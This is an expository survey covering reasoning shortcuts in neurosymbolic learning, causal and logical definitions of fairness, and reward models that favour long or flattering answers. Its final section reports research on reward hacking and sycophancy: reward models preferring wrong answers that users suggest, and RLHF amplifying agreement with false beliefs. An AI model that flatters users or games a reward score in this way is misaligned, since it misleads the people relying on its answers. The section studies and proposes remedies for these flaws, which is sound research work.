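Suppose there are two concepts, and an image lies at squared distances of 1 and 3 from their prototypes. The first concept gets a probability of 0.88 and the second 0.12. In an ordinary network, an image without concept labels affects the weights only through the rules. With prototypes, its resemblance to the labelled examples also affects the weights.

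The table shows DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. On the first two tasks, the prototypes used one labelled image per class. The pretrained network first learned from the same images and more than 150 altered copies. On BDD-OIA, both methods used 126 labelled images.

| Task | No concept labels | Pretraining on labels | Prototypes |
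|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

A handful of labels is almost enough to solve the digit task. On Kand-Logic, simple pretraining does nearly as well as prototypes, so the labels matter more than the prototypes. Prototypes also improved the final labels on Kand-Logic, so the original systems had not fully learned the task itself, and shortcuts were not the only cause of their low concept scores.

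The driving result is much weaker. The score doubled to 0.16, which is still very low, and the variation between runs (about 0.13 to 0.15) is larger than the gain. Prototypes did reduce the merging of different concepts, from 0.82 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 means the network uses every available value. Low scores on street scenes can also have causes other than reasoning shortcuts, such as small or rare objects that are hard to recognize.

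Each concept also needs labelled examples. On Kand-Logic, the F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled images, and to 0.42 when two had none. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that images of each concept form a separate cluster, which is easier for handwritten digits than for all the obstacles a driver might meet.

Labelling a few concepts thoroughly worked less well. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every image of a 4 or a 9 in MNIST-EvenOdd and left the other digits unlabelled, DeepProbLog's F1 score was only 0.01. They also tried two remedies that need no labels. The first encourages the network to use all the concepts about equally often. The second makes the network redraw the image from its concepts, so that it cannot easily represent two different digits as the same one. Neither remedy alone helped DeepProbLog much. Combining the labels for 4 and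 9 with the first remedy raised its score to 0.96, as high as prototypes did, but the same combination gave only 0.31 with semantic loss.

Redrawing also cannot rule out some shortcuts. A network that consistently reads 4 as 3 and 3 as 1 can still redraw each digit. In street scenes, the network would also have to redraw pedestrians and cars, which Marconato and colleagues consider impractical without further information about where each object is. They also warn that labelling concepts may not exclude every shortcut unless the labelled examples include every combination. In the published tests they summarise, concept labels and prototypes each prevented all shortcuts on the digit and shape tasks, but neither did on BDD-OIA.

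### Changing and checking the rules

A designer can instead make the rules more informative. For example, a rule that red and green lights never appear together would expose a network that labels a pedestrian beside a green light as a red light. This works only if the training data contains such scenes. Even then, a flexible network could satisfy the rule by not reporting the green light whenever a pedestrian is present. The added rule must also be true, and it is false at a junction where each lane has its own light.

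Adding a second task can have the same effect. In the digit example, the labels could include the product of each pair as well as the sum. Four of the original 60 readings would remain, because a network could swap 4 and 5, 2 and 3, or both, and still get both labels right: 4 and 5 have the same sum and product as 5 and 4, and likewise for 2 and 3. Marconato and colleagues incorrectly write that only the correct reading remains. A third label, for whether the first digit is larger than the second, excludes the swaps.

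Such cases are easy to miss when checking by hand. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use a program to search for them before training starts. They treat how the network reads each kind of image as an unknown, write the rules and labels as equations, and use a solver to look for every solution.

In an example from Takemura and colleagues, a network must assign the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four kinds of image, using each digit once. The digits for the first and fourth kinds must add up to 3, and so must those for the second and third. The solver finds eight solutions (2 × 2 × 2), because the pair {0, 3} can go to either pair of images and the digits within each pair can appear in either order. If a developer labels the second kind of image as 1, the third must be 2, but the first and fourth can still be 0 and 3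 in either order, which leaves two solutions. Takemura and colleagues give four, which is correct only if different kinds of image may share a digit.

If the solver finds shortcuts, a second algorithm adds constraints until only the intended reading is left. This takes at most k rounds for k shortcuts. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of readings, because a well-chosen label can eliminate many readings at once.

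Takemura and colleagues prove that a simpler check, which tests only whether any two concepts can be swapped, is not enough. In arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock, shifting all the values fits the rules even when no swap of two values does.

The full check takes a lot of computation, though. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. No efficient general method is known for any of these problems. The rsbench suite includes a program that estimates the number of shortcuts instead of counting them exactly. Such checks also assume that the network always assigns the same concepts to the same kind of image. They can prove that the rules and labels are enough to determine the concepts, but not that the network will learn them.

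### Differentiable logic programming

Takemura and Inoue's digit experiments illustrate the difference between having sufficient rules and learning from them. Takemura and Inoue write a logic program as a matrix and tie each network output to one logical statement, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". Training can then trace a broken rule back to the outputs that broke it.

Takemura and Inoue's main test uses the digits 0 to 4 and initially includes only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums determine how the network must read 0 and 1, but the last two allow three different ways to read 2, 3 and 4. For example, a network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. They then added 0 + 2 = 2, and later 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4. The table shows how many digits each system recognized, including NeurASP, an older system that connects a network to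 a logic solver.

| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the standard test images of these five digits. With four sums, the matrix method and NeurASP therefore probably recognized 0 and 1 and misread the other three digits, as expected from a reasoning shortcut. Zeros alone make up 19.1%, so Logic Tensor Networks may have answered 0 every time.

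Most of the systems fail in the later columns for a different reason. Once the data includes 0 + 2 = 2, the network must read 2 correctly, and the sums for 5 and 6 then determine how it must read 3 and 4. This leaves no shortcut, but training still does not find the only correct solution. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is far below guessing and does not change as the rules improve, which may indicate a setup problem. In a separate test with sums that wrap around, DeepProbLog did better than the matrix method at moderate difficulty.

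The paper's example rules raise another doubt. As written, the rule for a sum of 5 requires the network to read the first image as 2 and the second as 3. That is practically a concept label and would rule out the misreading that the test is meant to allow.

In a second test, Takemura and Inoue removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead gave the systems a rule: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s by never recognizing a 9 in an upside-down image. With semantic loss, the network avoided the answer 9 for all the upside-down 6s and recognized none of the upright ones. DeepProbLog and NeurASP also recognized no 6s. The matrix method recognized 92.3%, and DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, recognized 97.7%. On a second collection of handwritten digits, these rates were only 42.4%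 and 56.6%.

Takemura and Inoue attribute their method's success partly to the direct link between outputs and logical statements. They concede that the link alone is not sufficient, since NeurASP also has it but failed the second test. DeepStochLog passed that test without such a link. They also say their results cover only digits and may not carry over to realistic scenes.

### Systems that flag their own doubts

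When no remedy removes the ambiguity, a system can at least report which concepts are uncertain. Ordinary systems usually assign high confidence even to concepts they have learned wrongly. The BEARS method trains several concept extractors in a way that favors solving the task with different concepts. One might label a pedestrian as a red light, while another labels it correctly. Averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 0.5, but the decision stays certain because both concepts lead to "stop". If all the extractors agree about green lights, a user has more reason to trust that concept. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten extractors are enough in practice.

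A single network that treats concepts as independent cannot represent that either a pedestrian or a red light is present while leaving open which one. If it gives each a probability of 0.5, the chance that neither is present becomes 0.25, and the probability of stopping falls to 0.75. NeSyDM, a method that Emile van Krieken and colleagues published in 2026, can represent this uncertainty with one network. It fills in the concepts step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. In published tests, it matched or improved on BEARS in how well its confidence reflected its accuracy and in recognizing concepts in unfamiliar data.

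Neither method corrects the concepts, and a warning helps only if someone has time to act on it, which a passenger in a moving car may not. The warnings are more practical before deployment, when developers can label the concepts that the system is least sure about. Choosing those concepts with BEARS required fewer labels than choosing them by an ordinary system's confidence.

### Foundation models as a source of concepts

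Large pretrained models, often called foundation models, distinguish pedestrians from traffic lights before anyone adds a logic layer. Developers can use one to label concepts automatically, which would avoid labeling them by hand, the main drawback of the most reliable remedy. Marconato and colleagues caution that these models make mistakes about basic concepts, so their labels can introduce errors into training.

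A developer could also use a pretrained model as the concept extractor. Researchers have derived limits on the risk of shortcuts for pretrained extractors, which supports the idea in principle. But if training continues with only the final labels, the rule "stop if either" still doesn't penalize the model for confusing the two concepts. A larger model can represent the right reading but also more wrong ones, and the impossibility result applies to it unless something else restricts what it learns. Keeping the pretrained model's weights fixed would preserve its original concepts, including any mistakes.

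## Causal and logical definitions of fairness in automated decisions

Everyone agrees that a car should stop for pedestrians, so the main difficulty with the driving rule was getting a network to recognize them. People disagree, however, about what rule to follow when making decisions about people. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a college with two departments. Most of the women choose English, which accepts few applicants, and most of the men choose physics. The table gives invented admission figures.

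| | Physics | English | Whole college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women admitted | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 28 of 100 |
| Men admitted | 48 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 52 of 100 |

Physics admits 60% of its applicants and English 20%, regardless of gender. Yet the college as a whole admits 28% of the women and 52% of the men.

This violates demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive decisions in all groups. With the same applications and the same number of places in each department, the college would have to admit 40 women and 40 men. The only way to do this is for physics to admit all 20 women and half of the men, and for English to admit 20 women and no men. Demographic parity across the college would therefore require each department to treat women and men very unequally.

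Other definitions compare error rates. Equality of opportunity, for example, compares admission rates only among applicants who would succeed. Suppose 80% of the women and men in each department could complete the degree, and the departments admit only people who could. The college then admits 28 of 80 capable women (35%) and 52 of 80 capable men (65%), which violates the definition. But if only the 80 people admitted could complete the degree, the college would have made no errors for either gender, and the same admissions would satisfy it.

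Under causal definitions, fairness depends on how gender led to the difference. In this example, gender affects admission only through the choice of department. The policy is therefore acceptable to someone who considers that choice legitimate, but not to someone who objects to any influence of gender.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed the stricter of these causal definitions. Let A be a protected attribute such as race or gender, X the other facts known about a person, U the background factors that A does not affect, and Ŷ the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′,

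P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides concern a person with attribute a and facts x. The right-hand side gives the prediction this person would have received if the attribute had been a′ and the background factors had stayed the same. The steps are the same as in the earlier calculation about births in a more or less rural country.

To apply this to the college, we need an assumption about how people choose departments. Suppose people's leanings towards physics are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and women apply to physics if their leaning is above 0.8, but men apply if theirs is above 0.2. Three quarters of the women who applied to English would have applied to physics if they had been men. The average chance of admission for all the women who applied to English would then have been 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, compared with the 20% they actually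 had. The policy is therefore not counterfactually fair.

Kusner and colleagues wanted a fairness condition that applies to individuals because averages can hide discrimination. A policy that strongly favours half of a group and strongly disadvantages the other half may have no average effect.

The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to predict only from things the protected attribute does not affect. Doing this can require using the attribute itself. "Counterfactual Fairness" gives an example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge careful drivers of that race. If the insurer knows both race and car colour, it can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race and estimate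 how aggressively each person drives.

Kusner and colleagues' main experiment used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools to predict first-year grades from earlier grades, entrance exam scores, race and sex. They believed that race and sex influence both earlier grades and exam scores, so they could not use those grades or scores directly. One of their models assumes a hidden trait, "knowledge", which affects grades and exam scores but does not depend on race or sex. Another predicts earlier grades and exam scores from race and sex, and keeps only the residuals.

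A standard model with all the features had a root mean squared error of 0.873, and one without race and sex had 0.894. The error was 0.918 for the model that used the residuals and 0.929 for the one that used hidden knowledge, about 5% and 6% higher than for the model with all the features. To check the two standard models for unfairness, Kusner and colleagues used the hidden-knowledge model to simulate students' records as if their race or sex had been different. The predictions changed with race but hardly with sex, which had little effect on grades and exam scores in the fitted model. This check assumes that the hidden-knowledge model is correct, so it cannot test that model.

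### Allowing some causal routes

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, considered it a mistake to remove every effect of gender. They cite a well-known case at Berkeley, where graduate programmes rejected women more often than men because women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. In their view, this effect of gender is not unfair. Their definition changes the protected attribute only along the causal routes that someone has judged unfair. If Π is the set of unfair routes, D the decision and W the facts used for comparison, the condition is

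E[D_{Π,A,a′} | W] = E[D | W].

The left-hand side is the average decision if the attribute had the value a′ along the routes in Π and its actual value along all others. In the college example, Π contains only the direct route from gender to admission. The policy passes because, with each woman's department held fixed, that department would have treated her the same if she were a man.

Someone else could also put the route through department choice in Π, perhaps because schools discourage girls from studying physics. With a causal graph and enough data, a statistician may be able to estimate how strong a route is, but cannot determine from them whether it is legitimate. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, says in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that choosing the protected attributes is a value judgement that no automated procedure should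 make. Deciding which routes are legitimate is the same kind of judgement, so a college, a legislature or a court has to make it.

Once someone has chosen which causal routes are unfair, Chiappa and Gillam correct the affected information instead of discarding it. Suppose an employer's model predicts performance as half of a candidate's test score, minus 1 for women, and the test unfairly lowers women's scores by 4 points. A woman who scores 72 gets a prediction of 35. The direct penalty lowers her prediction by 1 and the unfair test lowers it by 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the corrected prediction is 38. Raising her score to 76 and removing the direct penalty gives the same result. An earlier method by Nabi and Shpitser averages over all possible test scores, so it would ignore how well she did.

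### Assumptions that data cannot check

All these calculations need a causal model. As with storks and births, different graphs can fit the same data. Even when everyone agrees on the graph, the equations can remain uncertain. In the college example, women with a leaning above 0.8 apply to physics. Suppose now that men apply to physics if theirs is below 0.8, so that the same trait attracts women to physics and puts men off. The proportions of applicants do not change, and even an experiment that could assign gender at random would give the same results. Yet the counterfactuals differ:

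| Woman's department | Actual chance | As a man, first model | As a man, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Physics | 60% | 60% | 20% |

For women who applied to physics, being a woman makes no difference to their chance of admission in the first model but triples it in the second.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations are generally "unfalsifiable even if interventional data for all variables is available", and say that people should treat them as provisional conjectures. One of their remedies is to require approximate fairness under several competing models at once. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends the approach because a causal model makes the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to criticize, but this doesn't help a college choose between the two models in the table.

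Bounds can help in such cases. *PC-Fairness* (2019) develops them for path-specific and counterfactual effects that the data do not fully determine. In the college example, the two models give the lowest and highest possible values. If the women who applied to English had been men, their chance of admission would have been between 50% and 60%, so the policy disadvantages them under any model with this graph. For women who applied to physics, the range is 20% to 60%, so their gender may or may not have helped them.

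### Whether race and sex can be causes

A different objection is that nobody can intervene on a person's race. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) cites the statisticians' motto "no causation without manipulation" and points out that an analyst has to specify what changing someone from white to Black would mean. It could mean changing only how others see the person, or also changing the family, neighbourhood and school the person had growing up. These two changes would affect an exam score differently.

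Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex are causes. They regard an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. For example, researchers can randomize the names on job applications. Silva also rejects the objection and recommends work on how to define the effects of variables with many components. He repeats a remark that many statisticians who deny that race and sex can be causes have worked for the company that runs the SAT, a college admissions test. This remark concerns their motives and does not answer their argument.

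The experiments with names are good evidence that a causal question about race can make sense. But they measure how an employer reacts to perceived race, which corresponds to the direct route. Counterfactual fairness also covers race's earlier effects on the applicant's education, which a new name on the application doesn't change. The objection is therefore much weaker against a path-specific definition that forbids only the direct route.

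*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes fairness criteria based on counterfactuals that do not require intervening on the protected attribute. It compares these with the usual interventional counterfactuals on the law-school data and finds that the choice between them can affect which models people should use.

### Policies that are worse for every stated aim

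Nilforoshan and colleagues ask what happens to a college that adopts these definitions. In their example, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation for college and test scores. The college sees only race and test score. It wants its students to graduate, and it may also want more students from a disadvantaged group. The value of admitting an applicant with features x is

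u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · (1 if the applicant belongs to the disadvantaged group, otherwise 0),

where λ ≥ 0 measures how much a decision maker values diversity.

They show that under counterfactual fairness the college must admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their test score. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 70% chance. The definition requires this to equal the average chance of the people she might have been as a member of the other group. Since none of them has a chance above 70%, they must all have exactly 70%. The same reasoning gives 70% for any remaining applicant. If the college also knows applicants' ages, and race doesn't affect age, it may select by age but still not by test score.

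Such a lottery can admit fewer disadvantaged students and produce fewer graduates than another policy would. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for 100 places at a college. The advantaged group has 60 high scorers and the disadvantaged group has 40. High scorers graduate 80% of the time and low scorers 40%. A lottery admits about 50 people from each group, and 60 of the 100 graduate. The college could instead admit all 40 high scorers and 15 low scorers from the disadvantaged group, plus 45 high scorers from the advantaged group. It would then have 55 disadvantaged students and 74 graduates.

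The lottery result assumes that any score could have become any other if the applicant's race had been different. The result does not hold if race shifts everyone's score by the same amount. For example, if being in the disadvantaged group lowers every applicant's score by exactly 50 points, the college can satisfy the definition by setting that group's threshold 50 points lower. The residual model of Kusner and colleagues assumes this kind of constant shift. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect that assumption to be false in practice, because race probably affects test scores in complex ways that differ between people. According to Silva, even an experiment could not distinguish a constant shift from one that varies between people, although the choice between them matters for counterfactual fairness.

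Their broader theorem covers path-specific fairness and two other causal definitions. One of these, counterfactual equalized odds, requires equal admission rates across groups among people who would graduate if admitted, and also among people who would not. For almost every possible population, a policy that satisfies any of the three definitions is worse than some available alternative for every decision maker in the family above. "Almost every" means that a population drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

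This is because an efficient policy sets one threshold for each group. With two groups, the number of places and the requirement about future graduates already determine both thresholds, so the requirement about non-graduates can hold only by coincidence. A fourth definition, counterfactual predictive parity, is less demanding and can be compatible with an efficient policy, but not in the paper's admissions example.

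Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for the non-causal version of equalized odds, so the theorem is not a case against causal reasoning in particular. The theorem also defines "better" only in terms of graduation and diversity, so someone who thinks different thresholds for different groups are wrong in themselves will not agree that the alternative is better.

Silva (2024) says that counterfactual fairness is meant for predictions about individuals, such as a first-year grade. A college that allocates scarce places, he says, can combine fair predictions with other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background. Silva's note is not a reply to Nilforoshan and colleagues, but this approach avoids the lottery. However, the final decisions then need not be counterfactually fair, so the definition no longer protects applicants in the way its name suggests.

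Silva also raises a difficult case, in which a business owner is more likely to default on a loan because her local community is prejudiced against her. A counterfactually fair prediction sets this disadvantage aside, but she still faces it after she gets the loan and may end up in debt. Silva answers that institutions should share the cost of failure, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for banks. Without such support, a bank would still have to either refuse her because of other people's prejudice or lend her money she may be unable to repay.

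### Is it only equal rates?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal definition adds little to the simple one, demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. In the law-school models, fair predictions depend only on background factors that have the same distribution in every group, so the predictions must too.

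Silva accepts this for simple models, but it isn't true in general. A counterfactually fair prediction may use a feature that differs between groups but isn't caused by group membership. For instance, if the women who apply to a college happen to be older than the men, a prediction that uses age can be counterfactually fair and still differ on average between the two groups.

The disagreement is mainly about the converse, that any predictor with equal rates can count as counterfactually fair. In their proof, Rosenblatt and Witter take such a predictor and define its output as the person's hidden background trait. Changing the person's group then leaves the trait, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. Silva objects that this treats a number the designer constructed as if it were a real cause.

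His counterexample is a predictor that measures how many standard deviations each person's score lies from their own group's average. If scores are normally distributed, both groups get the same distribution of predictions. Consider a woman who scores two standard deviations above the average for women. Had she been a man, she would have received the same prediction only if she also scored two standard deviations above the average for men. If the correlation between people's scores as women and as men is 0.5, her expected score as a man is only one standard deviation above the average for men. Researchers cannot measure this correlation because each person has only one of the two scores.

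The policy of admitting 40 women and 40 men to the college is another counterexample. It gives women who applied to English a 25% chance of admission. If they had been men, their chance would have been 37.5% under the first model of how people choose departments and 50% under the second.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that equal rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is fixed. They say their theorem applies to a designer who is free to choose the model. If designers have that freedom, counterfactual fairness places no limit on a predictor that already has equal rates, so the definition is useful only if independent evidence, or someone other than the designer, determines the causal model.

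They also compared the 2017 methods with two simple corrections that need no causal model. The first takes each person's percentile within their own group and gives them the prediction at that percentile of the whole population, so a Black man at the 90th percentile among Black men gets the prediction at the 90th percentile overall. The second does the same but assumes that predictions are normally distributed. The table shows errors from both papers on the law-school data, and whether Rosenblatt and Witter's statistical test found differences between the groups' predictions.

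| Method | Error, Kusner and colleagues | Error, Rosenblatt and Witter | Group differences found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.873 | 0.881 | yes |
| Race and sex removed | 0.894 | 0.933 | yes |
| Hidden knowledge | 0.929 | 0.936 | no |
| Residuals | 0.918 | 0.908 | yes |
| Percentile correction | – | 0.921 | no |
| Normal correction | – | 0.919 | no |

Both corrections have a lower error than the hidden-knowledge model and do as well on equal rates. They also keep the order of people within each group, which the causal methods change considerably. Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the simple methods outperform all the causal ones, but the residual model has a lower error than either correction and does worse only on equal rates. The two papers also report very different results for the model without race and sex, so small differences in the table may come from how each team trained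 its models.

Silva replies that such results cannot be used to judge the definition if the causal model is wrong. The residual model does appear to be wrong here. It assumes that the residual of an exam score is independent of race and sex, and Rosenblatt and Witter's test clearly rejects this assumption for their version of the model. A test can therefore refute some causal assumptions, although no test can confirm all of them.

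### Fairness as a logical rule

Logic Tensor Networks, which turn rules into degrees of truth that training can raise, can include fairness rules alongside the usual aim of accuracy. Kestel and Kern (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, write several definitions in this form, including

Equal rates: ∀x: P(x) ⊥ a(x)
Counterfactual fairness: ∀x: P(x) = P(cf(x))

Here P(x) is the prediction for person x, a(x) is the person's group, cf(x) is the person's counterfactual version, and ⊥ means "is independent of". The logic does not supply cf(x), so someone still has to provide a causal model to generate it, with all the difficulties described above.

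Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, were among the first to use such networks for fairness. They combine fairness rules with knowledge extracted from the trained network, much like the repeated cycle d'Avila Garcez recommends for neurosymbolic systems in general. According to Kestel and Kern, the rules in that paper concern demographic parity and disparate impact, which compares the groups' rates of positive decisions. The percentile correction is a simple alternative for that purpose, since it equalizes the groups' predictions directly and needs no retraining.

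Kestel and Kern tested whether the logic itself makes a difference. They used American census data to predict whether people with low incomes have public health insurance. They split the people into those recorded as white or Asian, 72.9% of whom had this insurance, and everyone else, 61.3% of whom had it. They trained an ordinary network, then continued training it in two ways, one with a Logic Tensor Network using the counterfactual rule and the other with an ordinary penalty for differences between P(x) and P(cf(x)).

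| Model | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 79.1% | 13.0 points | 9.1 points |
| Logic Tensor Network | 79.2% | 8.8 points | 4.5 points |
| Ordinary penalty | 79.4% | 9.1 points | 4.7 points |

Both methods reduced the gaps with no apparent loss of accuracy, and Kestel and Kern found no notable difference between them. However, they found that the ordinary penalty mostly moved the disadvantaged group's predictions towards those of the other group, while the logical version moved both groups' predictions towards the middle. The table gives a single value for each model, so the small differences could be due to chance. The fairness models also had extra training, which may have hidden a small loss of accuracy.

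The test provides little evidence about causal fairness because its cf(x) changes only the recorded race and leaves the person's other features unchanged. A network that never receives race as an input satisfies this rule perfectly. Deleting the race column would therefore have been the natural comparison, but Kestel and Kern did not include it. The remaining gap of about 9 points probably comes from other features related to race. The test adapts a 2026 method by Heilmann and colleagues, who generate counterfactuals in a more sophisticated way.

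Kestel and Kern value the logical version because a user can add or change a rule without designing a new penalty, though they do not claim that it scores better. Their example is a rule that everyone in a certain group must receive a positive decision, which shows that the method will promote any rule, fair or not. At the college, a rule for equal overall rates would push the English department to reject all its male applicants, while a rule for equal treatment within departments would leave the overall rates at 28% and 52%. Individual decisions can also still break the rules. Logical Neural Networks, a related design, are meant to guarantee that their rules are followed, but Kestel and Kern know of no one who has used them to reduce bias.

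ProbLog4Fairness (Adriaensen et al., 2026) builds on DeepProbLog and uses logic to describe how bias got into the data. Suppose a user states that past assessors recorded 20% of qualified women as unqualified. If a woman has a 40% chance of being qualified according to the records, the program infers a true chance of 50%, because 80% of 50% is 40%. This correction is easy to read and question. But if the assessors misjudged only 5% of qualified women, the true chance is about 42%, and users cannot tell from the records alone which error rate is right.

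## Reward models trained to ignore length and flattery

An assessor who records qualified women as unqualified passes that bias on to any model trained on the records. Developers of language models run a similar risk because they train the models on people's opinions about which of two answers is better.

A rater reads a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

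P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred by a rater, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains a language model to produce high-scoring answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A simpler alternative, best-of-N, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

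If raters tend to choose long answers, or answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn to reward length and agreement. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models on questions that each model could judge correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. On school mathematics problems, an older model favoured correct answers padded to about 480 words. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to reduce length bias, penalized padding, so a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one.

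### How optimization enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a language model is optimized against such a score. In the idealized case, the probability of an answer y after training is proportional to

(probability of y before training) × e^(β·r(y)),

where a larger β means stronger optimization. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and agreement adds one point to an otherwise constant score. With β = 1 the share of agreeing answers rises to 40%, and with β = 3 to 83%. Best-of-16 would pick an agreeing answer 97% of the time, because it needs only one among the sixteen.

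A model that never agreed with the false belief would not change, since there would be no agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement just enough to keep it from rising above its original rate. In this example the penalty is one point. Applying the penalty in practice requires knowing that the belief is false and detecting which answers agree with it.

### The causal remedy on one pair of answers

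In a causal graph of the rating, the rater's choice depends on both the quality of the answer and irrelevant attributes, such as length. The aim is a reward model whose score depends only on quality. This applies counterfactual fairness to length instead of gender.

Suppose a user writes, "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Is that right?" Answer A is "No, the capital is Canberra." Answer B uses 105 words to agree with the user and praise Sydney. A hypothetical reward model gives one point for being correct, 0.01 per word and half a point for agreeing with the user. A scores 1.05 and B scores 1.55, so the model predicts that raters will prefer B 62% of the time.

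One remedy is to generate pairs of answers that differ in a single attribute. "No, the capital is Melbourne" has the same length as A and also contradicts the user, so a label that prefers A can only increase the weight on correctness. To reduce the weight on length, the developer can show A and B under an unrelated question, such as how long to boil an egg, and label them a tie. Neither answer is any use there, but B still scores a full point more for its length. With Δ for the difference in scores, the penalty for a tie is

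−½[ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)],

which is 0.81 here and falls to its minimum of 0.69 when Δ = 0. If training on many such pairs doubled the weight on correctness and cut the weight on length to 0.002 per word, A would score 2.01 and B 0.71, and the model would prefer A 79% of the time.

The half point for agreement remains. The Melbourne answer contradicts the user just as A does, and a question about eggs contains no belief to agree with. Rewriting A to name Sydney would help, but it would change both correctness and agreement.

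The other remedy uses only existing answers. The developer groups them by length and penalizes the reward model if its scores are distributed differently across the groups. This works much like an invariance penalty, with length groups in place of domains.

### Penalizing dependence on an attribute

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, chose the penalty because they consider it very hard to produce, say, the 50-word version of a 100-word answer. Their causal reward model (CRM) minimizes

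−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ · Σ MMD(scores in group m, scores in group m′),

where the sum covers all pairs of groups, and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. An "unconditional" version compares all answers. A "conditional" version compares chosen answers only with chosen ones, and rejected with rejected.

To test it, they planted a spurious correlation in a set of 1,727 examples. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen answer in 80% of them and the rejected answer in the rest. They then trained language models on the resulting reward scores and sampled 50 answers per test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional version reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional version to 19.8%.

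The gap between the two versions probably comes from the penalty itself. A perfect reward model that ignores the phrase would give every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0. Answers with the phrase would then average 0.8 and answers without it 0.2, so the unconditional penalty would penalize the model even though it ignores the phrase. Equal distributions are therefore not necessary for ignoring an attribute when quality and the attribute are correlated for some other reason, although Wang and colleagues describe them as a necessary but not sufficient condition.

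The test is also easier than handling real flattery. The penalty targeted a phrase that the experimenters chose, and the user's suggested answer in their template is correct, so a model that says "you are right" isn't agreeing with a mistake. On a separate test of how much race, gender and age affect decisions, the average effect fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional version and to 0.058 with the unconditional one, so the unconditional version did better, reversing the earlier ranking. On film reviews, the conditional version reduced the influence of irrelevant topics but lowered accuracy by up to 21 points. A developer would therefore have to test both versions.

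### Rewriting answers one attribute at a time

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced Crome, a method that generates pairs of answers for training. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. Crome also places pairs of answers, including the rewritten ones, under unrelated questions and labels them ties. A clearer answer is often longer, so a rewrite for clarity can accidentally reward length. Clarity doesn't help when the answer is to a different question, so the tie trains the reward model not to favor the extra length.

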